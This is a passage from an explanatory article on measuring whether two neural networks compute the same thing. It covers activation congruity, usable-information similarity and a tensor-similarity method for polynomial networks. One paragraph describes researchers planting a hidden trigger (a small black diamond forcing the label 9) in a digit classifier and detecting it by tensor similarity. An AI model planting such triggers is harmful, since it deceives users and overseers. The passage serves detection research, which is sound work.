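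A nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits can also keep its predictions when its activations change. Researchers reshaped its activations on 1,024 images to look like a picture of two elephants, and its predictions on the training images stayed the same. Ordinary training probably produces less arbitrary activations. In the linear networks, the solutions that best withstood random changes to their weights had activations that reflected the structure of the task. Training that favours small weights may push networks towards such solutions.

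Congruity partly avoids the problem because it compares all layers, and a later layer that uses a value differently will often have different activations too. But two networks could both store whether a subject is singular even if only one uses that information to choose the verb. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends changing the stored information and checking whether later steps respond as expected. One way to do this is to exchange activations between the two networks.

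*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion by using a stricter definition. If two representations are equally good for reconstructing the input, they are also similar for every task whose answer depends only on the input. However, this guarantee covers only the information the representations preserve, so the networks could still process that information differently.

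### Comparing weights instead

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) proposes a comparison that needs neither variants nor test inputs. It works for networks that replace the usual nonlinear functions with multiplication, so their outputs are polynomials of their inputs. The method collects each polynomial's coefficients in a tensor, a table with many dimensions, and calculates a form of cosine similarity between the tensors. The score is 1 exactly when the networks compute the same function, apart from a positive scaling factor.

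Tensor similarity can reveal differences that ordinary test data would miss. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a digit recogniser to label any image containing a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on clean images didn't reveal the change, but tensor similarity did.

The method can't be applied directly to GPT-2 or Pythia, which have a different architecture. It also compares whole functions, not the steps that produce them. A network that adds *a* and *b* first and then *c* computes the same polynomial as one that adds *b* and *c* first, so the two would score 1. Researchers could compare individual layers instead, but they would first have to decide which layers correspond.
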